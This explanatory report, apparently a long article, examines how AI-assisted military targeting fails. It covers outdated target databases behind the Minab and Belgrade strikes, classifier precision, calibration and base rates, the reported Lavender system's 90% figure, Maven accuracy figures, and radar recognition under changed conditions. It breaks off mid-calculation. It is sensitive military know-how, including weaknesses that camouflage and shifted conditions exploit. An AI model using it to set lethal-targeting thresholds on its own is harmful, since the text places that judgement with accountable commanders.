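The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence agency, is responsible for the official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). It dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in updates. The Pentagon's April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg reviewed, still treats MIDB as authoritative.

MIDB holds both the target lists and the no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack. If nobody has updated the database to show that a target is now a school, the site will still be on the target list and missing from the no-strike list, so checking one list against the other will not reveal the error.

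At least two other systems let analysts write remarks on imagery, and neither has historically been connected to MIDB. A remark in either system changes the official record only if someone copies it over. The revised doctrine says that the whole targeting enterprise should share standard data and avoid local databases, but also that no single system for doing so exists.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote in 2020 that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and was "unable to meet current needs". Its replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), will automate more of the work, but the full transition is years behind schedule and both systems are now in use. CNN's sources traced old Iranian data to both. A new database can make records easier to update, but copying a ten-year-old description into it does not update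 the description.

Staff have cleared such backlogs before, but slowly. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for places such as Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the agencies set out to update several thousand outdated target records there. Updating the critical information took more than a year, so a force that discovers the problem a week before a war can't expect to fix it in time.

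People who do targeting are scarce as well. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said the career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do the work. He also said that nothing excuses a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

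### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

An earlier American error, made without modern AI, occurred on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. A US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency a few hundred metres away.

George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the failure to a House committee that July. The CIA had proposed the target and had its correct street address, but had no map that marked the building. An officer estimated its position from the numbering of addresses on nearby streets, a method that can guide someone on foot but isn't precise enough for bombing. The position the officer chose was the embassy's. Reviewers then checked the location against databases that still listed the embassy at the address it had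 left in 1996. An intelligence officer doubted the location and told colleagues, but the attack went ahead. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

The Minab target had the right location but an old description, whereas the Belgrade target was correctly described but wrongly located. New satellite pictures could have exposed the Minab error, but Tenet said that pictures of the embassy in Belgrade showed no flags or markings to identify it. Asking which organisation occupied the building at those coordinates could have exposed the Belgrade error, and diplomats who had visited the new embassy knew the answer.

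In both cases, nobody had updated the protective record, and someone's doubt never reached the people who could cancel the strike. These errors can therefore occur with or without AI, but software changes how many old records a force can act on in a day.

### How quickly records go wrong

Suppose, as an invented example, that a force has 1,000 records that were all correct seven years ago, and that 2% of the sites change use each year. After one year 98% of the records are still right, and after two years 98% of that 98%. After seven years the share that is still right is

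0.98⁷ ≈ 0.87

so about 13% are wrong, or 130 records in 1,000. Simply multiplying 2% by seven gives 14%, which is slightly too high because it counts some sites twice. The calculation assumes that a site never returns to its old use.

A wrong record does not always mean a civilian site. The 130 might include an empty lot, a clinic and a depot that now houses a different unit, and the force can't tell which is which without checking each one.

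The answer depends heavily on the rate of change, which probably differs between a purpose-built airfield and an ordinary building that a unit is using temporarily. The table shows three invented rates.

| Sites changing use each year | Wrong after 3 years | Wrong after 7 years | Wrong after 10 years | Time until 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 4.9% | about 10 years |
| 2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 18.3% | about 2½ years |
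| 8% | 22.1% | 44.2% | 56.6% | about 7 months |

Errors can be concentrated in a few sites even when the average rate of change is low. If 800 of the 1,000 sites change at 0.5% a year and the other 200 at 8%, the average is still 2%. After seven years about 116 records are wrong, and about 88 of those are for the 200 fast-changing sites. Checking these 200 first would find most of the errors with a fifth of the work.

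Before the Iran war, according to CNN's sources, analysts refreshed mobile and higher-threat targets first and left fixed sites until later. That order makes sense for keeping locations current, because launchers move, but a building's use can change while its coordinates stay the same.

Older records also support less confidence. Suppose an analyst was 95% sure seven years ago that a building was a naval facility. If there is a 13% chance that its use has changed since then, the figure today is about 0.95 × 0.87, or 83%, before any new evidence, and a program that still displays 95% is showing a seven-year-old estimate.

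A force can estimate how many of its old target records are no longer true by checking a sample. For example, staff could draw 200 seven-year-old records at random, check each one thoroughly, and count the errors. If 26 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 13%, and the true rate is probably between 9% and 18%. The sample has to be random because records that someone already had reason to reopen are likely to contain more errors than the rest. No such estimate is public for the Iranian target list.

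### Checks on an old record

The ageing calculation has to start from an observation date, and each attribute in the record needs its own, including the position, boundary, use and occupants. At Minab, the data on the Guard facility was more than ten years old, according to CNN's sources, although analysts had reviewed the building several times since. A single "last reviewed" field could have shown a recent date above a description from a decade earlier.

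An expiry date sets the age at which a record must be checked again. Where 2% of sites change use each year, a force that accepts at most 5% wrong records has to re-check each one about every two and a half years. The rule for handling expired records matters more than the exact interval. In CNN's account, commanders could set warnings aside and still approve the target. A stricter system would mark an expired target as unverified and block approval until an analyst had checked it again or a named commander had recorded a reason for going ahead.

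Commanders could object that such a block might protect a real and dangerous target because of a paperwork lapse. The harm would be serious when the enemy is about to fire, but much smaller for a building on a list that staff have kept for years. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets differs from deciding quickly in combat, especially when one's own side chooses when to start.

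US doctrine includes a process, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind each target, including new imagery and disagreements about what the target is. The process is optional for the commander. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command did vet targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether it started the process set out in doctrine.

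Fresh imagery helps most when somebody compares it with older imagery. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers normally look over planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours and have a computer compare old and new pictures of anything odd. But a reviewer who sees only the current picture has little reason to find it odd. A walled building beside a base looks like part of the base, and the wall becomes informative when an older picture shows that it is new. The comparison should therefore come first and cover every site.

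Public sources can show how a building is used when a picture can't. Reuters found the school's website, with dozens of photographs of pupils, and a local business listing that pictured a sign reading "Girls School". The school's network gave its address as "behind Asef Brigade", a Guard missile unit, so a search for the base could have led to the school. But public listings may be wrong, out of date or planted by the enemy, so a match should send the record to a person, who can look for independent signs such as the people a satellite apparently photographed in the schoolyard in December 2025.

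The last check is a deliberate search for evidence that would disqualify the target, and the file should record that search whether or not it finds any. Most staff who work on a nomination are trying to complete it, and they can do that by collecting facts that fit. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told Turse that imagery and initial intelligence are only a starting point, whichever agency supplies them. For Minab, someone trying to disqualify the target would have asked what the building would look like if the Guard had left. Separate entrances, play markings and children in the yard would be more likely at a school than at a naval facility.

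### What automated re-checking can catch

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and disqualifying facts. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. In June, the Pentagon also announced an effort to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, for similar checks. Some targeting experts hope to compare records automatically with public maps.

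Software is well suited to parts of this job. It can find every undated attribute, compare thousands of pairs of pictures and look up every set of coordinates on a map, and it can do this at any hour, even in the week before a war. It could very plausibly have found the Minab school from the listing alone.

An inconsistency check can find an error only if the program has two pieces of information that disagree. If Maven had received the old classification and an old picture that seemed to match it, a program comparing them would have reported no problem. The 2019 remark contradicted the classification, but it was in a separate system. Maven draws on more than 150 data inputs, and nobody has said publicly whether that system is now one of them. A tester should ask for the list of sources that the re-check reads and find out which of them ultimately get their data from MIDB.

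Some changes leave no trace that a program can find. Families may move into a barracks without altering the outside, or a clinic may have opened last week. A re-check can also repeat an error that all its sources share, as the maps and databases did in Belgrade. In these cases, a clean result means only that the program found nothing in the data it had.

This example uses invented numbers to show what a good tool might achieve. Suppose 130 of the 1,000 seven-year-old records are wrong, and the tool flags 80% of the wrong records and 5% of the right ones. It would flag 104 wrong records and about 44 right ones, and miss 26 wrong ones. About 3% of the 852 unflagged records would be wrong, compared with 13% of the original 1,000. If an analyst needs half an hour to check each flag, checking all 148 would take 74 hours of work, which 20 analysts could finish in less than four hours.

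That would be a large improvement for a modest amount of work, but it depends on what people do next. If commanders override every flag, all 130 wrong records stay on the list. If reviewers come to trust a clean result and stop looking for themselves, some of the 26 they might have caught will get through. This is automation bias, relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and testing the software alone won't measure it.

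The claim that the new functions have caught "some anomalies" doesn't include how many they missed or how many false alarms they raised. To estimate both, a tester could mix old records of sites known to have changed use with records of sites that haven't, and give the tool only the data that existed before anyone discovered the changes. Minab would be a poor test case because the developers knew about it when they built the functions. The mix should include changes with no visible sign and cases where the only contradicting note is in another system. The tester should then follow each flag to the approval screen and count it as a miss if the approving officer never sees it.

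## Measuring how often a target classifier is right

The classifier gave the vehicles at Harrow Yard a score of 0.82. To find out how reliable such a score is, a tester runs the classifier on objects already identified by other means and counts the mistakes. The same mistakes can produce very different percentages, depending on which total the tester divides them by.

### Four outcomes and three rates

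Suppose a classifier has to find missile transporters. Testers count a true positive when it flags a real transporter and a false negative, or miss, when it fails to flag one. They count a false positive when it flags a farm lorry and a true negative when it doesn't.

Three rates summarise these counts. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are real targets, and recall is the share of real targets that the classifier flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the classifier flags.

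In an invented test, the classifier examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are transporters. It flags 90% of the transporters and 5% of everything else.

| | Transporters | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged objects are transporters, so precision is about 15%, despite a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. A reviewer would see five or six wrong flags for every right one, because the other objects outnumber the transporters by 99 to 1 and wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms.

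Now suppose that half of the 10,000 objects are transporters, perhaps because all the pictures come from a known missile base. The same classifier flags 4,500 transporters and 250 other objects, so about 95% of its flags are right. Only the base rate has changed, meaning the share of real targets among everything examined. The general formula is

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

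With this classifier, two flags in three are right at a base rate of 10%, and fewer than one in fifty at 0.1%.

Israeli intelligence had a similar problem. Dwoskin (2024), in *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, a Washington Post investigation, reports that Hamas operatives often used the Arabic word for "watermelon" as code for a bomb, and that the software could not tell a coded conversation from one about fruit. Most people who mention watermelons presumably mean the fruit, so a program that catches every coded use will still mostly flag people who are not talking about bombs.

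### What "95% accurate" leaves out

Accuracy usually means the share of all answers that are right. In the first test, the classifier correctly classified 90 transporters and 9,405 other objects, an accuracy of about 95%. A program that never flagged anything would have been 99% accurate. At the missile base, the classifier's accuracy falls to 92.5%, although its flags are far more reliable there.

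To interpret an accuracy figure, readers therefore need to know what the objects were, what the conditions were and how common real targets were. It is easier to tell a lorry from a house than a missile transporter from a crane truck, and easier at noon than at dusk. Testers should report recall and the false-alarm rate separately for each kind of object and set of conditions. They can then calculate precision at the base rate the force expects, and again at a lower one, since nobody knows the real base rate exactly.

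### When a score of 0.95 is right three times in four

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the cases that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.80 are real targets. To check this, a tester groups cases by score and counts the real targets in each group. The table shows an invented result for 1,000 cases.

| Average score | Cases | Real targets | Share real |
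|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.65 | 200 | 114 | 57% |
| 0.75 | 200 | 126 | 63% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 138 | 69% |
| 0.95 | 200 | 150 | 75% |

A reliability diagram plots these groups, with the score along the bottom and the share of real targets up the side. If the classifier were perfectly calibrated, the points would lie on the diagonal. Here they lie below it, and the gap grows as the scores rise. A reviewer who takes a score of 0.95 literally expects one mistake in 20 cases, but the classifier makes five.

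The Brier score summarizes such errors in a single number. For each case, the tester subtracts the outcome (1 for a real target, 0 for anything else) from the classifier's score, squares the difference, and averages the results. A lower average is better. For a score of 0.95, the squared difference is 0.0025 if the case is a real target and about 0.90 if it is not. The top group in the table averages about 0.23, and would have averaged 0.19 if the classifier had given every case in it a score of 0.75.

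Brier scores also depend on the base rate. If 1% of objects are real targets, a program that gives every object a 0.01 probability of being a target gets a Brier score of about 0.01, which looks excellent even though the program cannot tell targets from other objects. Testers should always compare a classifier's Brier score with the score from that kind of constant guess.

A classifier that is well calibrated in a test may be poorly calibrated in use if the mix of objects changes. Suppose half the objects in the test were transporters, and 82 of every 100 objects that scored 0.82 were transporters. If transporters make up only 1% of what the force photographs, there are 99 other objects for each transporter, instead of one. For every 82 transporters that score 0.82, 18 × 99, or 1,782, other objects would now get the same score. An object with that score would have about a 4% chance of being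 a transporter, even though the screen still shows 0.82. This assumes that only the mix of objects has changed, and that each kind looks the same as it did in the test.

### How many test cases are enough

A supplier may report that a classifier made no errors in 300 trials. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about one in twenty. An error rate near 1% is therefore still plausible after a perfect test. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without an error rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without an error.

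Even a 1% false-alarm rate can make more than half of a classifier's flags wrong. If the 300 trials all used objects other than transporters and the true false-alarm rate is 1%, the classifier would produce 99 false flags and 90 true ones among the 10,000 objects in the first example.

The calculation also requires independent trials. If the 300 pictures show 30 vehicles from ten angles each, a classifier that recognises a vehicle from one angle will probably recognise it from the others. In the worst case the tester effectively has only 30 trials, and an error rate near 10% is still plausible.

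Recall is hard to measure when targets are rare. If 1% of objects are real targets, a random sample of 1,000 objects contains about ten. If the classifier finds nine of them, its true recall could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Testers therefore often add real targets to the test. That is sensible as long as they don't present the precision from this enriched test as the precision to expect in the field.

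### Who chooses the threshold

Someone has to set the minimum score at which the software flags an object. Raising this threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall, because the software drops doubtful objects, some of which are real targets.

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Call the probability that an object is a real target *p*, the cost of a false flag *F* and the cost of a miss *M*. On average, flagging the object costs (1 − *p*) × *F* and not flagging it costs *p* × *M*. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

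*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false flag is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.9, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. This rule works only if the scores are calibrated. At a threshold of 0.9, a quarter of the flags from the overconfident classifier in the table would be wrong.

The harm from a mistaken flag depends on what people do next. A low threshold makes sense if an analyst spends half an hour investigating each flag, because a mistake wastes only that time. If a flag leads almost directly to a strike, a mistake may kill a family, so a force that cuts back on review has to raise the threshold.

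By the same formula, a threshold of 0.9 implies that a false flag is nine times as bad as a miss, and a threshold of 0.6 implies that it is one and a half times as bad. An engineer can change the threshold by typing a number, but engineering can't determine how much worse it is to kill a bystander than to let a fighter escape. A commander has to make that judgement with legal advice and answer for it, within legal limits that apply whatever the ratio. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, describes setting this threshold as arguably the point where human involvement matters most. The target file should record who set the threshold, when and for what use.

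### The 90% figure for Lavender

A published error rate for Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly marks people as suspected militants, comes from anonymous officers. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI that generated targets. They said the system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and marked 37,000 people at its peak.

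About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked. According to Abraham, they found 90% of the results correct, and the army then allowed officers to adopt the system's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. Ynetnews and others repeated the 90% figure, but they took it from the Guardian, which had received the same officers' accounts from +972.

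Because the sample came from people already on the list, the 90% is an estimate of precision. Precision is the right measure of how many names on the list are wrong, and random sampling is a sound way to estimate it. If the sample contained 300 people, 30 of them wrongly listed, the true error rate was probably between 7% and 14%. On a list of 37,000, that is roughly 2,600 to 5,200 wrongly listed people.

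The same errors produce a very small false-alarm rate. If 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, they made up about 0.16% of the non-militants in Gaza's population of 2.3 million. A spokesperson could truthfully have said that the system left more than 99.8% of civilians unmarked. The sample also can't be used to estimate recall, because reportedly nobody checked a sample of people the system had not marked.

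It isn't clear what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham writes that they checked for affiliation with Hamas, but also that the other 10% did not belong to its military wing. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force, so a police officer might be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the checkers used the term as loosely, more than 10% of the people on the list were not fighters.

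The threshold also changed. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors kept demanding more. He also said that when the military defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to mark police and civil defence staff. Abraham reports no new accuracy check after the threshold changed. As an invented example, suppose a list of 10,000 names is 90% right and a lower threshold adds 10,000 more, of which 60% are right. Precision on the whole list drops to 75%, but staff who relied on the original sample would still quote 90%.

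A strike can miss the right person even when the name is correct. B. said that a Hamas member might give his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else, and the strike would then kill that person at home with his family. In other cases the marked man was not in the house. If 90% of names are right and the man is present in 80% of strikes (the 80% is an invented figure), a militant is there in only 72% of strikes.

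B. defended the statistical approach, saying he trusted it more than he would trust a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right, but testing his claim would require soldiers and software to judge the same cases, and no such comparison is public. The closest evidence concerns a different task. Two people told The Washington Post that an audit found one language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer would have been.

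### Twenty seconds, or three minutes to five hours

B. told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each marked person and reviewed dozens a day. He checked only that the target was male, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. This check catches women the system marked by mistake, but not civilian men.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a response to the Guardian, saying that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It added that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

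In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, gave a lecture that fits badly with the first part of the denial. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch (2024) believes was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. According to Abraham, who obtained footage of the lecture, the officer said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold. But he also said that people make the final decisions, which supports the second part of the denial.

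The evidence on how people made those decisions is mixed. The Washington Post reports that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel could take from three minutes to five hours. Staff originally needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the military reduced this to one at the start of the war. This process is stricter than the one B. described. But a soldier told the newspaper that in some cases poorly trained colleagues attacked people without confirming Lavender's predictions, and another person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male.

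Later writers have each taken one side of this. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how West Point cadets use algorithmic advice, say in a footnote that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect", citing Dwoskin. Her article does not go that far, because it also describes strikes with little or no checking. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a strongly critical essay in +972, writes of targets "approved in seconds" without mentioning the longer reviews.

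Most likely, practice varied between units and over time, and some reviews were as short as B. said, though nobody outside the military can say what share were. The two investigations may have drawn on some of the same people, so they may support each other less than they seem to. The military could settle much of this by publishing how long staff spent on each approval and how often they rejected a name.

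### Who decides what the right answer was

Testers need a correct answer, called ground truth, for every test case. They can create it for vehicles by parking a real transporter in a field beside a decoy and a crane truck. They cannot do this for membership of an armed group, so they treat an analyst's judgement as the correct answer, although analysts also make mistakes.

Lavender reportedly uses positive-unlabelled learning, which makes the problem worse. Developers give the program data on some people they believe to be militants and on a large unlabelled population, and it scores everyone by similarity to the first group. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), an interview about their research on Lavender, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak says that the scores are based on only a few confirmed cases. The unlabelled group contains both civilians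 and undiscovered militants, so when the program flags someone in it, developers cannot tell from the data whether it has found a militant or made a mistake.

Human Rights Watch concludes that such a process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That seems too harsh if the scores only help decide whom to investigate first, but fair if they replace the investigation. The known cases may also be unrepresentative. B. told Abraham that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and did not know who they were, so the developers may have had few reliable examples of the people they most wanted the system to find.

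The people who check a sample need evidence that the program did not use. If a checker reads the same phone records and can see the program's rating, the checker's agreement with it proves little. A better test hides the ratings, mixes marked and unmarked people, and has two analysts judge each file separately, with "cannot tell" as an allowed answer. People whom analysts investigated and rejected as targets are among the few civilians whose status someone has examined, so their files are worth keeping for this test. The public accounts of Lavender do not explain what evidence its checkers used or whether they could see the ratings.

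A strike doesn't establish whether the classifier was right, because a destroyed house doesn't show who the dead were. If staff record a dead man as a militant because he was on the target list, they are treating the list as evidence of its own accuracy. If developers later train the system on that record, any mistake in it will be labeled as a correct answer.

Poor records can make it impossible to work out a classifier's error rate afterwards. A former senior official told The Washington Post that "everything was treated as the same" in the reports that went to commanders, whether an algorithm or a human source had produced the finding. He doubted that even the people preparing the reports knew the difference. An investigator working from those reports could count the wrong targets but not tell how many came from the software.

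Checking strikes afterwards requires separate evidence, such as captured membership records, site visits or interviews with neighbours, and many cases will stay unresolved. Suppose investigators examine 200 people killed as marked militants and confirm that 90 were militants and 30 were not, but cannot resolve the other 80. The true share of militants is between 45% and 85%. The force can report 75% if it drops the unresolved cases, or 85% if it counts everyone as a militant unless proven otherwise.

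## Testing the classifier in conditions it was not trained for

The calculations so far assumed that a missile transporter looks the same to the classifier in use as it did in the test, but it often won't. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. If real targets only become rarer, the formula for precision still works with the new base rate. But if the objects look different, recall and the false-alarm rate change too, and a tester has to measure them again.

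Suppose developers trained the Harrow Yard classifier on summer satellite photographs of a desert. A new satellite may have a coarser camera. Pictures from a low angle show the side of a vehicle rather than the roof seen from overhead. Haze and snow hide edges, a forest gives a green background, and at harvest the roads fill with long farm vehicles that rarely appeared in the training pictures. The enemy may bring in a new model of transporter, and the enemy also hides the transporters it already has. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half the targets because they are camouflaged.

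### The Air Force and Maven figures

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program worked well under ideal conditions, with data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slanting angle. With data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost straight above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was 90%. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

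The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell which change lowered the accuracy to 25%. That figure is also a rough one, given in speech without the number of trials. For a reviewer, the program's confidence is more worrying than its low accuracy. If its confidence scores had fallen along with its accuracy, it could have sent the doubtful cases to an analyst.

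The best-known figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Military Times's summary of the report, the software correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which also summarises the report, adds that the analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps and that the training data emphasised deserts.

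Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who published a book on Maven in 2026, has described how its algorithms performed worse outside the desert. She told The Wire China that accuracy dropped to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms couldn't recognise tanks or objects in snow, and they couldn't distinguish tanks that had lost their turrets, which made them useless for assessing damage. US forces then gathered more satellite pictures, including some of the long line of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and suppliers retrained the algorithms. The scores began to recover, but this took time, and a future war may not provide as many images for retraining.

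The 60% and 84% could be recall or the share of labels that were right, and the published summaries don't establish whether the analysts and the software judged the same pictures. Manson says that the Maven team at first had no human baseline. Neither figure shows how many false alarms there were, though Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, notes that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong.

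Even if the software is worse than the analysts on average, it may find things they miss. During one raid, Kraus writes, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. If the two figures, 60% for the software and 84% for the analysts, are recall and the misses are unrelated, the software and the analysts together would miss 0.40 × 0.16, or about 6%, of the objects. If the software finds only what the analysts also find, they would still miss 16%. A tester can measure how much the misses overlap by recording which objects the software and the analysts each missed.

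Officials have since said more about Maven's speed and number of users than about its accuracy. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that performance has by all accounts improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no accuracy figure. It also distinguishes the recognition algorithms from the platform that displays their results, so the improvement may not extend to the labels the algorithms assign.

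Recent accounts suggest some progress but continuing problems. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says developers showed General Caine an algorithm that could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but that target recognition on the drones themselves had not succeeded. In July 2026, a senior soldier involved in trials of a drone-hunting aircraft said its recognition software was improving but still needed work (Defense Daily, *Media Gaggle With Sgt. Maj. Kellen Rowley*). The 60% is therefore probably out of date for Maven, but there seems to be no public figure to replace it.

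### Radar pictures with the vehicle removed

Controlled experiments can separate the effects of conditions that change together in a war. Much of the public research uses synthetic aperture radar, which builds pictures from radio echoes and so works at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years the main benchmark, or shared test set, has been MSTAR, which the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) reports that it contains more than 8,000 target pictures. They show ten types of vehicle: four light armoured vehicles, two tanks, an artillery vehicle, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer.

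In the standard test, researchers train a program on radar pictures taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees, then test it on pictures taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks get about 99% right. But the ground around each vehicle is nearly the same in the training and test pictures, and researchers warned in 2004 and 2005 that programs were using the ground to identify the vehicles.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured the effect with a modern network. He blanked out the middle of every picture, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained and tested the network on these frames. It still identified the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

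This shows that the ground is enough to identify most of the vehicles, but not that a network relies on the ground when it can also see the vehicle. An experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya summarises, gives more direct evidence. When they removed the ground from the test pictures, the network's accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Part of the fall may be due to the blanking, which made the pictures unlike anything in training.

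The classifier could have the same problem at Harrow Yard. If most transporters in its training pictures stood in walled yards, it might give a score of 0.82 to any long vehicle in a walled yard.

### New scenes, new angles and missing vehicles

A newer benchmark, ATRNet-STAR, has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Guessing the type would score 2.5%. In the benchmark's official scene-change test, networks are trained on two simple scenes and tested on three cluttered ones. Shaya trained separate networks on whole pictures, on the vehicle alone and on the background alone.

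| What the network saw | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Removing the background lowered accuracy slightly in familiar scenes but raised it by eight points in new ones, so what the network had learned about the background was making it less accurate in new scenes. A larger model pretrained on about 180,000 radar pictures did not solve the problem, reaching only 16.8% accuracy on whole pictures from new scenes.

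The radar's angle mattered about as much. With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy was mostly above 80% at the training angles when training used only one or two. It averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of pictures over more angles did not help.

Shaya also tested what happens when a reference library has gaps. Thirty vehicle types had training pictures at the test angle, while the other ten had pictures only at an angle 45 degrees away. The network named those ten correctly in just 9% of cases, compared with 22% when no type had pictures at the test angle. It labelled almost 90% of their pictures as one of the thirty. It named the thirty correctly about 69% of the time, so someone who checked only those would have had little warning of the problem. Shaya calls the wrong answers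 confident, but he reports the labels the network chose and not the scores it gave them.

Unlike the ten types, a vehicle the enemy introduced last month would not be on the network's list of types, so any label except "unknown" would be wrong.

These results come from one author's preprint, which used civilian vehicles, one main network and fairly small training sets, so the exact losses may not carry over to a military system with far more data. There is stronger evidence that accuracy falls sharply in new surroundings. Networks using this kind of picture also had accuracies between 13% and 34% in the official tests of ATRNet-STAR, and Maven's detection scores in Ukraine fell to a similar level.

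A change in conditions can make a classifier's confidence scores unreliable, as well as its labels. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) compared methods for keeping a classifier calibrated after such a shift. Some methods that did well on artificially degraded pictures did poorly on natural shifts, such as a change of hospital or camera. The paper's own method had the smallest calibration error on hospital tissue slides but was only competitive on satellite pictures. None of these tests involved military targets, but they suggest that a supplier who tests a classifier by adding computer-generated fog to clear pictures has only weak evidence of how it will perform in real fog.

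### When the software should decline to answer

A classifier that can't recognise a picture should abstain, which means returning "unknown" and sending the case to an analyst. The simplest rule is to abstain whenever the highest confidence score is low. That rule would have failed with the Air Force program, because its confidence scores stayed high.

Out-of-distribution detection tries to measure directly how unfamiliar a picture is. A network converts each picture into a long list of numbers, and similar pictures usually get similar lists. The software can calculate how far a new picture's list is from those of the training pictures and decline to classify the picture if the distance exceeds a chosen limit. Developers might set the limit so that 5% of familiar pictures exceed it. A tester then has to measure what share of unfamiliar pictures exceed it, using kinds of pictures that the developers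 didn't have when they set it.

The classifier may label an unfamiliar picture correctly and mislabel a familiar-looking one. For example, a crane truck that closely resembles a transporter could lie well within the chosen distance and still be mislabelled.

Some checks don't depend on the network. The software has the angle of each picture, so Shaya suggests calculating how far that angle is from the nearest reference picture of each candidate vehicle, and deferring to an analyst if the gap is large. A force could do the same with the sensor, the month and the region. If no training picture came from a snowy province, the software can report that before anyone reads the score.

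Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels, chosen so that the set contains the right label a stated share of the time. Suppose a tester wants that share to be at least 90% and has 99 pictures with known answers that the developers did not use in training. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) For each picture, the tester notes the score that the classifier gave to the correct label, then sorts the 99 scores from highest to lowest. The cut-off is the score in position

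(99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90

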